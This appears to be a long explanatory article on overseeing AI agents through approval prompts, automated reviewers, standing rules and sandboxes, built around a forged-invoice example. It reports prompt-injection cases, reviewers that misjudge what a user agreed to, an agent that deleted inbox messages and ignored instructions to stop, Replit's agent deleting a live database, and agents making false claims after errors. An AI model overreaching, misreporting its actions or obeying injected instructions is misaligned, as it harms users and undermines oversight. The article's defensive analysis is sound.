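Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through that many requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so the drop may partly reflect which testers remained. Even so, the average catch rate may not apply when an attacker chooses to act.

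The "no penalty" condition is the one an owner can change most directly. If half of the office manager's refusals led someone to block the sender, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes would fall from 78% to about 56%. If every refusal did so, the attacker would get only one attempt, with a 40% chance of success. For this to work, the software must let her mark a refusal as suspicious, and someone must act on it, because a refusal alone doesn't show whether she suspected fraud or just wanted to pay later.

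### Inattention or correct trust

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are approving carelessly, because nearly all of the agent's requests may deserve approval. A perfect approver in the example would allow all 24,950 harmless requests and refuse the 50 harmful ones, for an approval rate of 99.8%. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, takes the 93% as evidence that human approval has become a formality, but that conclusion holds only if many of the approved requests should have been refused.

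Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate for permission requests suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which indicates that the same population of users will push back on some things. But a plan offers much more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another. The difference in rates would be evidence of inattention only if permission requests deserved refusal about as often as plans do.

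"Trust" can mean two things here. The office manager may check every payment, find nothing wrong and approve. Or she may have learned that the agent is reliable and stopped checking, the sensible neglect that Herley described. Her approval rate is high in both cases, but her catch rate stays high only in the first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect pressure to keep the work moving, as well as trust or fatigue.

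Most of Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so they probably weren't checking carefully. Hossain and colleagues' figure is weaker evidence of carelessness, because two thirds of their harmful requests looked harmless unless the volunteer could relate them to the agent's earlier steps, which the conventional request didn't show. Those volunteers may have read every word and still lacked the evidence to refuse. A low catch rate can therefore result from missing information in the request rather than carelessness by the approver.

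The developer survey gives mixed evidence about whether people save their attention for the actions that need it. Fewer developers approved without close review when an agent asked to read sensitive files than when it asked to use the internet, which suggests some selectivity. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. The opposite would be expected if their trust took proper account of the stakes.

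To tell the explanations apart, an owner needs to know at least what share of harmful requests the approver stops and what share of harmless ones she allows. If she approves both kinds about equally often, her answers don't depend on whether a request is harmful. If she allows nearly all the harmless requests and stops most of the harmful ones, her high approval rate reflects good judgement.

Other records help explain a low catch rate. The software could log how long each request stayed on the screen and whether the office manager opened the invoice behind it. An attentive approver should spend longer on a new account number than on the monthly payment to the printer, whereas someone clicking by reflex would spend about the same time on both. Well-founded trust should also rise and fall with the agent's reliability, so if an update makes the agent worse, she should check more once she has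 seen a few errors.

Changes over time are harder to interpret, because the agent may improve while the person grows careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines this problem in human reviews of agent-written code. Among 400 repeat reviewers, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The study looks separately at 108 reviewers who had reviewed code from at least two agents. If one agent's code had improved, approval should rise mainly for that agent, whereas a reviewer who had become less careful should approve more code from all of them. This comparison isn't conclusive on its own, since several agents might improve over the same period. A stronger test would give people the same harmful request at different times and measure whether they catch it less often as they gain experience.

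All of this requires knowing which requests were harmful, and ordinary records contain very few harmful ones. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing agents' actions. Even with good logs, harmful approvals are hard to find because they are rare. Of the 23,250 requests that the office manager approved, 20 were harmful. If the bookkeeper checked a random 500 of those approvals against independent records, she would find no harmful action about two times in three. She might then conclude that the approval step works, although 40% of the harmful requests had passed. Planting requests whose correct answers the owner already knows is one way to get more cases.

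## Choosing which actions a person must approve

With 100 requests a day and a catch rate of 60%, the office manager lets through 20 harmful actions a year. The owner can try to improve her catch rate, or he can change which actions reach her. Agent products offer five main arrangements for this, and many combine several.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
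| Approval of every action | The approver | Just before each action | Harm she doesn't recognise or doesn't look for |
| Approval of a plan | The approver | Once, before the work starts | Departures from the plan, and harmful details it left out |
| Standing rules | Whoever writes the rules | In advance, for a whole class of actions | Harmful actions in an allowed class, and whatever the approver permits under "ask" |
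| Automated reviewer | A model or program | Just before each action | Actions it wrongly treats as safe or authorised |
| Sandbox | Whoever sets its limits | In advance | Harm inside the limits or through a permitted exit |

### Approving each action or the whole plan

Requiring approval for every action lets the person who requested the work decide once the details are known. But approvers tend to exempt actions from review. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that runs a Python program. Since a Python program can do nearly anything its user can, such a rule removes most of the protection. An owner who requires approval for everything should check the settings from time to time, because they may no longer match the policy.

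With plan approval, the office manager approves the agent's plan once. On Monday she might approve a plan to read the week's invoices, compare them with the supplier list and pay those that are due. She can spot a misunderstanding, such as the agent planning to pay an invoice the company disputes. But if the forged Northgate invoice arrives on Tuesday, paying it fits the plan. Wang and colleagues note more generally that new sub-goals emerge while an agent works, so nobody can list every permission beforehand. The plan would stop the forgery only if it named the accounts and amounts and the software refused everything else, which would make it a set of standing rules for one task.

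### Standing rules

A standing rule enforced by software doesn't depend on a person staying alert. If the owner allows the agent to read one folder, the software can check every attempt exactly. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the agent has no such check. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

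Rules are easiest to write in terms of consequences, such as "never delete anything", but the software then has to know which tools delete things. Yan built a program in which a model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool into categories. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. These tests used ordinary tool descriptions, but a malicious toolmaker could write a misleading one.

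Approval rules also tend to loosen. Wang and colleagues observe that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that products have no principled way to narrow it again. An owner could at least give each rule an expiry date.

Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic research, in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. None fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 tended towards one of two extremes, either constantly asking the user for approval or relying on an automated reviewer that users could do little to inspect or control.

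### What 113 people did with three of the arrangements

Yan ran an experiment comparing approval of every action, automated review and user-written rules, and registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting email in the morning to an airport trip and tidying up in the evening.

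The stated tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

One group allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. A second group used an automated reviewer, a model whose decisions were generated before the study. It allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

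| | Every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate for overreach requests | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time either.

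Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 15 ran under an "allow" rule and 133 ran because a participant approved them when asked. Both of the day's actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, so waiting to decide may have seemed sensible.

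The experiment doesn't explain why this group approved so many requests. Selection could account for part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But even counting those automatic refusals, this group had the smallest share of overreach blocked of the three. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to how well the arrangement works.

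In the automated-review group, by contrast, the model had sent every overreach action to a person, so a participant had approved each one that ran. A more accurate automated reviewer would not have stopped any of them.

Yan's study has several limits. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no real money or messages at stake. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, who make up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the rules group was still 25.0 points below the group that approved every action, a similar gap.

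The overreach label is also debatable. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 allowed the call to the airport, and many of them may have thought it a good idea. Without that item, the shares blocked are about 68%, 60% and 45%, in the same order as before. But someone who approved the travel insurance may also have wanted it. The experiment therefore measures how strictly people hold an agent to its stated task, rather than how often they would stop a fraud.

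Yan suggests that software should rely less on asking for approval by default. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients.

### An automated reviewer

In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated reviewer as a research preview. Anthropic says the software first allows actions that are on a fixed list, such as reading files, or that a narrow user rule permits. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier's quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through whatever the first one flagged.

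The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages because they can contain injected instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision passes to a person.

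Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

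In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Later results looked better. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its tester study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed synthetic attacks to defeat the classifier, and improvements cut the miss rate on these from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

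*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison of six existing systems, including auto mode, found a weakness that these figures don't capture. It tested the systems on 682 programming tasks designed to tempt or trick an agent into doing harm. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. In a second test, which hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were between 35.3% and 94.1%.

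The researchers attribute these failures to judging a command by its text. They give the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary build files. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed and has a model judge the result before anything becomes permanent. Harmful outcomes fell to 6.7% in the first test and 7.8% in the second.

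Wu, Chen and colleagues evaluated their own method and ran each task once. They also replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI, so their result for auto mode concerns its design more than the product customers use. Their method can reverse changes to files but not a payment that has left the bank, which matters to the company in the example. A reviewer that reads only "pay Northgate £4,180" cannot tell whether the payment is harmful, because that depends on whose account number it is. A reviewer that reads only `make clean` has the same difficulty.

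In their May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that risk-adaptive screening, in which the amount of checking depends on an action's risk, had "zero production adoption". This claim is now out of date, and it was doubtful even then, since their survey ran to April and Anthropic had released the preview of auto mode in March. Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex also has an automated review mode. But auto mode usually sends a blocked action back to the agent, whereas the company in the example needs a reviewer that sends it to the office manager.

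### A sandbox

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can affect instead of evaluating each action, and the agent works within those limits without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, in which the operating system restricts the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses. The sandbox needs both restrictions. If the agent could reach any address, it could send out the files it can read, and if it could change any file, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. When the agent tries to go beyond the limits, the user gets an approval request.

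Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm got through. It also comes from programming, where most commands affect only the programmer's own machine. The office manager's requests all concern payments and outgoing emails, which must leave the sandbox to be useful, so a sandbox would hardly reduce her 100 requests a day.

The sandbox could still protect her from changes she never hears about. A forged email can't lead the agent to alter the supplier list if the owner has made the list read-only, but the sandbox permits the change if he leaves the list in a folder the agent can edit. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and that one with write access to a project can still modify it. The most limited version of the sandbox covers only shell commands,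 while the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run outside it.

Owners can also set limits too loosely. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic has revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along network routes it had permitted.

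### When fewer requests make matters worse

Suppose the owner installs an automated reviewer that sends the office manager only 10 of the 100 daily requests but misses 15% of the harmful ones. Of the 50 harmful requests a year, 7.5 run without anyone seeing them and 42.5 reach the office manager. If she catches 90% of those, she approves the other 4.25. About 12 harmful actions then run each year, compared with 20 before.

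That result depends on her catch rate going up. An action is now stopped only if the reviewer flags it and she then refuses it:

combined catch rate = (1 − reviewer's miss rate) × approver's catch rate

To match the old arrangement, the combined rate must reach 60%, so she must catch at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71%, of the harmful requests that reach her. If she still catches only 60% of them, between 24 and 25 harmful actions pass, and the reviewer has saved her a great deal of work but made the company less safe.

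She will probably do somewhat better. If she used to spend 30 seconds on each of 100 requests, the same 50 minutes now give her five minutes each, which is long enough to ring a supplier. Harmful requests are also more common, at about 1 in 59 instead of 1 in 500. But the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that people still miss many targets at that frequency, so she probably won't reach 90% unless she also uses the extra time to check.

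People in Yan's automated-review group saw 10 requests instead of 18, and 7 of the 10 were overreach, yet they blocked slightly less of the overreach than people who judged every action. If the office manager caught 53.9%, as that group did, about 27 of the 50 harmful actions would pass. She might also be less careful because she knows an automated reviewer has already checked the rest.

The formula assumes that she is equally good at catching the harmful requests the reviewer flags and those it misses. The company loses less than the formula predicts if the reviewer mostly misses well-made forgeries that she would have approved anyway, and more if it mostly misses payments that look normal but that she would have recognised as wrong because she knows the suppliers. The owner can check this before switching over by running the reviewer silently alongside her for a few weeks and looking at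 the requests she refuses that it would have let through.

### Sorting the actions

To choose the right arrangement for each action, the owner should first ask whether the agent's work requires that action. If it doesn't, "never" is the right rule and won't hinder the work. If it does, four questions help the owner decide.

1. **Can someone undo it before it does harm?** A misfiled invoice can go back where it belongs. A payment usually can't.
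2. **Does it reach outside the organisation?** An outgoing message or payment affects people who never agreed to the agent's mistakes, and the owner has no control over what happens next.
3. **Does it involve sensitive information?** Reading a file changes nothing, but it gives the agent data that a later message could leak.
4. **Is it new?** A first payment to an account carries more risk than the twentieth, and a person is more likely to notice something about it.

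Anthropic and Yan use similar criteria. Anthropic's auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Yan's categories combine the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on others.

Actions that the agent can reverse, that stay inside the company and that involve nothing sensitive can run in a sandbox with a backup. An action that is irreversible or reaches outside needs a narrow rule if it is familiar and a person's decision if it is new. The automated reviewer can handle cases in between, where a mistake would be embarrassing but cheap. For the company, the result might look like this:

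| Action | What matters | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices, draft replies | Reversible and internal | Sandbox, with a daily backup |
| Pay a known supplier a usual amount at the account on record | Irreversible and external, but familiar | "Allow" rule with a limit per payment and per day |
| Make any other payment | Irreversible, external and new | Office manager approves after an independent check |
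| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects all later payments | Office manager approves after the same check |
| Answer a routine question from an existing customer | External but familiar, and cheap if wrong | Automated reviewer |
| Email a new address or attach customer data | External, and new or sensitive | Office manager approves |
| Open payroll files | Sensitive, and no part of the agent's work | "Never" rule |

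The change of bank details shows why the owner has to consider what an action makes possible later. The change is an edit to an internal file that anyone could reverse in a few seconds, but once the agent has made it, a fraudulent payment to Northgate looks like a familiar one and goes through under the "allow" rule.

For the same reason, the software must use a record that the agent cannot change to determine what counts as familiar. The daily limit matters because an attacker who learns the limit for a single payment could split a large theft into several payments below it.

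### Whether to keep routine approvals

Anthropic argues for removing most approval requests, because an automated reviewer that makes some mistakes is better than a person who has stopped reading the requests or has turned them off. Teams and companies that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because keener users adopted it sooner.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because a user's instructions are rarely precise enough for a model to work out everything they permit, and only the user knows some of the missing information. They add that a model acting as a reviewer is open to the same kinds of manipulation as the agent it reviews. They also note that none of the products they surveyed relied on a model alone, but the spread of auto mode has since weakened this argument.

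Anthropic's design partly addresses the objection about manipulation, because the classifier never receives the web page or email that carries the attack. An attacker has to mislead the agent into proposing an action that looks acceptable on its own. The objection about intent is harder to answer, and Anthropic's own analysis supports it, because the classifier typically erred by misjudging what the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

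The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic's evidence concerns people who approve a stream of mostly harmless commands, while the argument from intent is strongest for the few actions where only the user knows what she meant. The owner can accept both by asking the office manager to approve new accounts and unusual payments, but not routine actions.

AI developers, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026 similarly recommended that people decide at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also favoured graduated approval, in which an agent gains more freedom by showing that it is reliable.

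That takes a lot of evidence. By the earlier arithmetic, ringing a supplier about a £4,180 payment is worthwhile if more than about one such payment in 3,700 is fraudulent. To be 95% confident that the rate of bad payments is lower than that, the owner would need about 11,000 consecutive payments that someone had checked and found correct, which would take more than ten years at 20 payments a week. Even then, the record would come from a period in which nobody had seriously attacked the company, and an update to the agent's model could immediately make it obsolete.

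An agent's track record can justify dropping approvals where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to tolerate, such as misfiled invoices or clumsy emails. For payments, the owner has better grounds for relaxing approval if the bank's limit caps a single day's losses.

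## Writing approval requests that people can judge

When a payment to a new account reaches the office manager, what she catches depends partly on what the request contains. Suppose the software shows her this:

> The agent wants to use the payments tool: pay Northgate Supplies, invoice 2291. Details match the supplier list.
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

If a payment request leaves out the account number and anything to compare it with, an approver can read every word and still not be able to tell a genuine payment from a forged one.

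### What an approver needs to know

An approver needs to know what the action will do. For a payment, that means the amount, the date and the receiving account, since a supplier's name doesn't determine where the money goes. She also needs to know whom and what the action affects, because an email to one customer may carry an attachment full of other customers' addresses. And she needs to know whether anyone can undo the action, so she can judge how much care it deserves.

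An approval request should also show where the instruction came from. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), every action of a secure agent should trace back to an instruction from a user whose identity the system has verified. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead obeys a line in the email telling it to forward all files. The Northgate payment is less clear-cut because the office manager did ask the agent to pay the week's invoices, but the account number came from a stranger's email. Labeling the payment "requested by you" would wrongly suggest that the manager had also supplied the account number, so the request should give the source of each important detail.

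The experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. One of its four groups of 20 volunteers saw only a short description, and the other three saw fuller requests. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send the company's auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so the description alone gives no reason to refuse.

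| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quoted the user's restriction at the top. Above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare that statement with the restriction.

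Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, volunteers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful actions when shown the consequence than when shown the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30 harmful actions, so a single sentence may be too short for those cases.

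Fuller requests also take longer to judge and lead to more refusals of harmless actions. At the volunteers' speeds, 100 requests a day would take the office manager 55 minutes instead of 27. If their approval rates held for her, about 12 harmful actions would pass each year instead of 27 or 28, but she would also refuse about 1,450 more harmless ones, or more than 90 for each extra harmful action she stopped. The difference in approvals of harmless actions was only 7 out of 120, so it could be chance. The extra time and refusals may be justified for large payments but hardly for routine emails, which is another reason to ask her about fewer actions.

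### Commands that conceal their effects

Programming agents often show the approver a command without explaining what it does. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative; some reports involved both.

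One of the researchers' examples is a request to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs a script called `setup.py`, so approving it authorises whatever the script contains, but the command doesn't show the approver what that is. Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. When they asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a multi-line script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards.

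Clearer wording could have directly helped only in the 31 reports with an uninformative request, because nobody reads requests that are approved automatically. However, Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn on automatic approval because they get too many uninformative requests. Their collection can't show how often either problem causes harm in ordinary use, since it includes only cases that someone chose to make public.

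They built a file system that asks about a command's effects instead. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. The build command runs without an approval request, and the file system holds back any changes until the user has reviewed them. If the component tries to read the user's private login key, the file system pauses it and asks the user whether to allow this. In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task with this system and 0.9 times without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. A program answered the requests in this test, so the test doesn't show whether people judge these requests better.

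### More information can be harder to use

Adding detail to approval requests may have limited benefit because many people don't read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study from October 2026, surveyed 115 software practitioners, using questions based on interviews with 18 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

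Many of these practitioners wanted to see more, including 57.9% who wanted lasting records of what the agent had done. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning that agents already display, because of time pressure, tiredness or the amount of it. The researchers concluded that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and that tools should make important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used easier to find. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also found the fuller requests more demanding. Their average workload score on a standard questionnaire rose from 27 with the short description to 44 with the log.

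The practitioners cared about whether they could reverse an action as well as what type of action it was. Deleting a backed-up file worried them less than making an irreversible change to the system. The study therefore proposes that requests show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when it can't. The file reports suggest that this information would often matter. Of the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved losses that were not fully recoverable, and another 29% took substantial work to repair.

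The proposal is plausible but untested. It rests on what people recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities said about their own habits. Wrongly telling users that a deletion can be undone could also do harm by encouraging them to approve it quickly. The software should therefore describe a deletion as reversible only after confirming that a backup exists.

The answers a request offers need as much thought as its description. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The study recommends separate answers for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small usability study, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always allow" simply to make requests go away. After trying an interface that offered narrower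 permissions, 15 of the 16 preferred it.

### Making the display match the action

Researchers have shown that attackers can make approval displays misleading. A well-written request therefore protects the company only if the software meets three security requirements.

The first is that the software must carry out exactly the action it displayed. When the office manager approves £4,180 to a particular account, the software should store those details and compare them with the payment order just before sending it. If anything has changed, her approval no longer counts and the software must ask again. In the design described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the program that hosts the agent performs this comparison, and each permission is used up when the action runs, so one "yes" can't release two payments. For an email attachment, the approval should cover the file's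 contents as well as its name.

The second requirement is that the description must not depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing, so the software should fill in the request from the tool call and from records the agent can't edit. An agent fooled by an attacker will repeat the attacker's story, and an agent that has made a mistake may not know it. In the file reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. One agent reported no problems right after erasing a file.

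Hossain and colleagues' system takes its statements from a monitor that records each tool call and its effects and never reads the agent's explanation. In a separate test on 120 harmful actions, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and lacked the evidence to decide on six. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong summary could produce automation bias, so they recommend linking each statement to the events behind it and marking where evidence is missing.

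Third, the request must appear somewhere the agent can't write. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a security design for agents in web browsers, the browser itself sends the request to the user over a protected channel, and only for the most sensitive actions. The company in the example could have the office manager approve payments in the bank's own app, which shows the order the bank has received, rather than in a chat window where the agent also posts.

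### Designs meant to restore attention

Even a complete and accurate request doesn't help if the person approving it has stopped reading. One remedy for this habituation is to vary how requests look. Vance and colleagues used the four variations that had held attention best in earlier brain scans: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling window and a window that grew as it appeared. In their app-store experiment, varying the warnings slowed but did not stop the decline in students' refusals.

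Varying a message's appearance can irritate people. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by Campus Technology (2018) that even a few variations can have a substantial effect over time, but that the trick is to get people's attention without annoying them. A new look also adds no information, so the office manager still can't judge the payment if she studies "details match the supplier list" for longer.

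Approval requests should highlight changes in their content. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. A new account number in the usual place could go unnoticed in the same way. Payment requests should also look different from everyday notifications, because *The Fog of Warnings* found that how much habituation spreads from one kind of message to another depends on how similar they look.

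A more forceful warning may make people refuse more often without improving their judgement. In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 42 students respond to simulated payment screens with and without a fraud warning. The warning lengthened the average decision from 1.66 to 2.41 seconds but did not change how often the students refused. In a second experiment with 47 students, red warnings led to more refusals than blue ones, and commands led to more than reminders. But the payments differed only in size and none was marked as fraudulent, so the extra refusals don't show better judgement.

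Forced deliberation makes a person think before accepting what a machine proposes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three methods with 199 participants who made decisions with an AI system's help. Depending on the method, participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the system's advice, or ask to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received a recommendation with an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

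Those participants had evidence to think about, and an approver needs evidence too. A compulsory ten-second wait on each of 100 daily requests would take the office manager nearly 17 minutes a day, and she could spend that time looking at another window instead of checking the requests. It would be better for the software to make her find the account number herself before showing her the agent's version.

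Number matching does something similar for logins. The login screen displays a number, and the employee must type it into the app on her phone instead of tapping "accept". If an attacker is logging in, the number appears on his screen, so she can't let him in just to stop the notifications. Microsoft has required number matching for login notifications in its Authenticator app since May 2023. It adds a few seconds to each legitimate login, and it fails if the attacker persuades the employee to type a number he gives her. The Uber attacker, who claimed to have posed as IT staff, could have tried this on the contractor.

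### The Northgate request, rewritten

The owner can combine these ideas in a new request for the same payment:

| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| Heading | £4,180.00 to an account this company has never paid |
| Payment | To "Northgate Supplies" for invoice 2291, today. Account number hidden until you complete the check below. |
| What has changed | The last 14 payments to Northgate went to a different account. |
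| Source | You asked the agent to pay this week's invoices. The new account number came from an email sent from outside the company on 2 October. |
| Undo | Not possible once sent, and the bank may be unable to recover the money. The supplier's contract allows 30 days to pay. |
| Check | Ring Northgate on the number in the signed contract. Type the last four digits of the account number they give you. |
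| Answers | Pay once (if the digits match) / Decide later / Refuse, block any other payment of this invoice and alert the owner |

The heading now describes what the action will do and the main reason for caution, instead of naming a tool. This information comes first because someone who has approved hundreds of payments may not read much further. The payment details come from the order waiting at the bank, and the software cancels the approval if the order changes.

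The request no longer includes the agent's assurance that the details match the supplier list, because the agent can edit that list and a match proves little. Instead, it includes a comparison with past payments, drawn from the bank's history, which neither the agent nor the sender of an email can alter.

The source line separates what the office manager asked for from what the stranger supplied. She can see from the line about undoing the payment that a mistake would probably be permanent, and from the contract terms that she has time to check. The software doesn't use the invoice's due date, because a forger could write "due today" to hurry her.

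The check adapts number matching. The software hides the new account number until she has typed four matching digits, so that she can't copy them from the request instead of calling, and then shows it in full. If Northgate has changed banks, the digits match and she can pay. If the email was forged, Northgate will give her the old number and the software will block the payment. She could still copy the digits from the forged email, but she would have to deliberately skip the call, whereas "Allow" took one click. Because a call takes about three minutes, the software should require one only for new or changed accounts.

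"Always allow" is gone because it could release later payments that she would never see. "Decide later" lets her put off a payment without making it look like suspected fraud. A refusal applies to the whole invoice, so the agent can't try again with a smaller amount or another account. The alert lets the owner block the sender before the next attempt.

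## Supervising an agent while it works

Approval requests cover only the actions that the software holds back. In the example, the agent sorts invoices, answers routine customer questions and pays known suppliers their usual amounts without asking anyone. If it makes a mistake in that work, only a supervisor can stop it in time, so the office manager keeps the agent's activity open on a second screen when she can.

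### Four steps before the money goes

Suppose Northgate sends invoice 2304 and, two weeks later, a reminder with the same invoice attached. The agent mistakes the reminder for a new bill and starts to pay the invoice again. The "allow" rule lets the payment through because the amount is usual and the account is the one on record.

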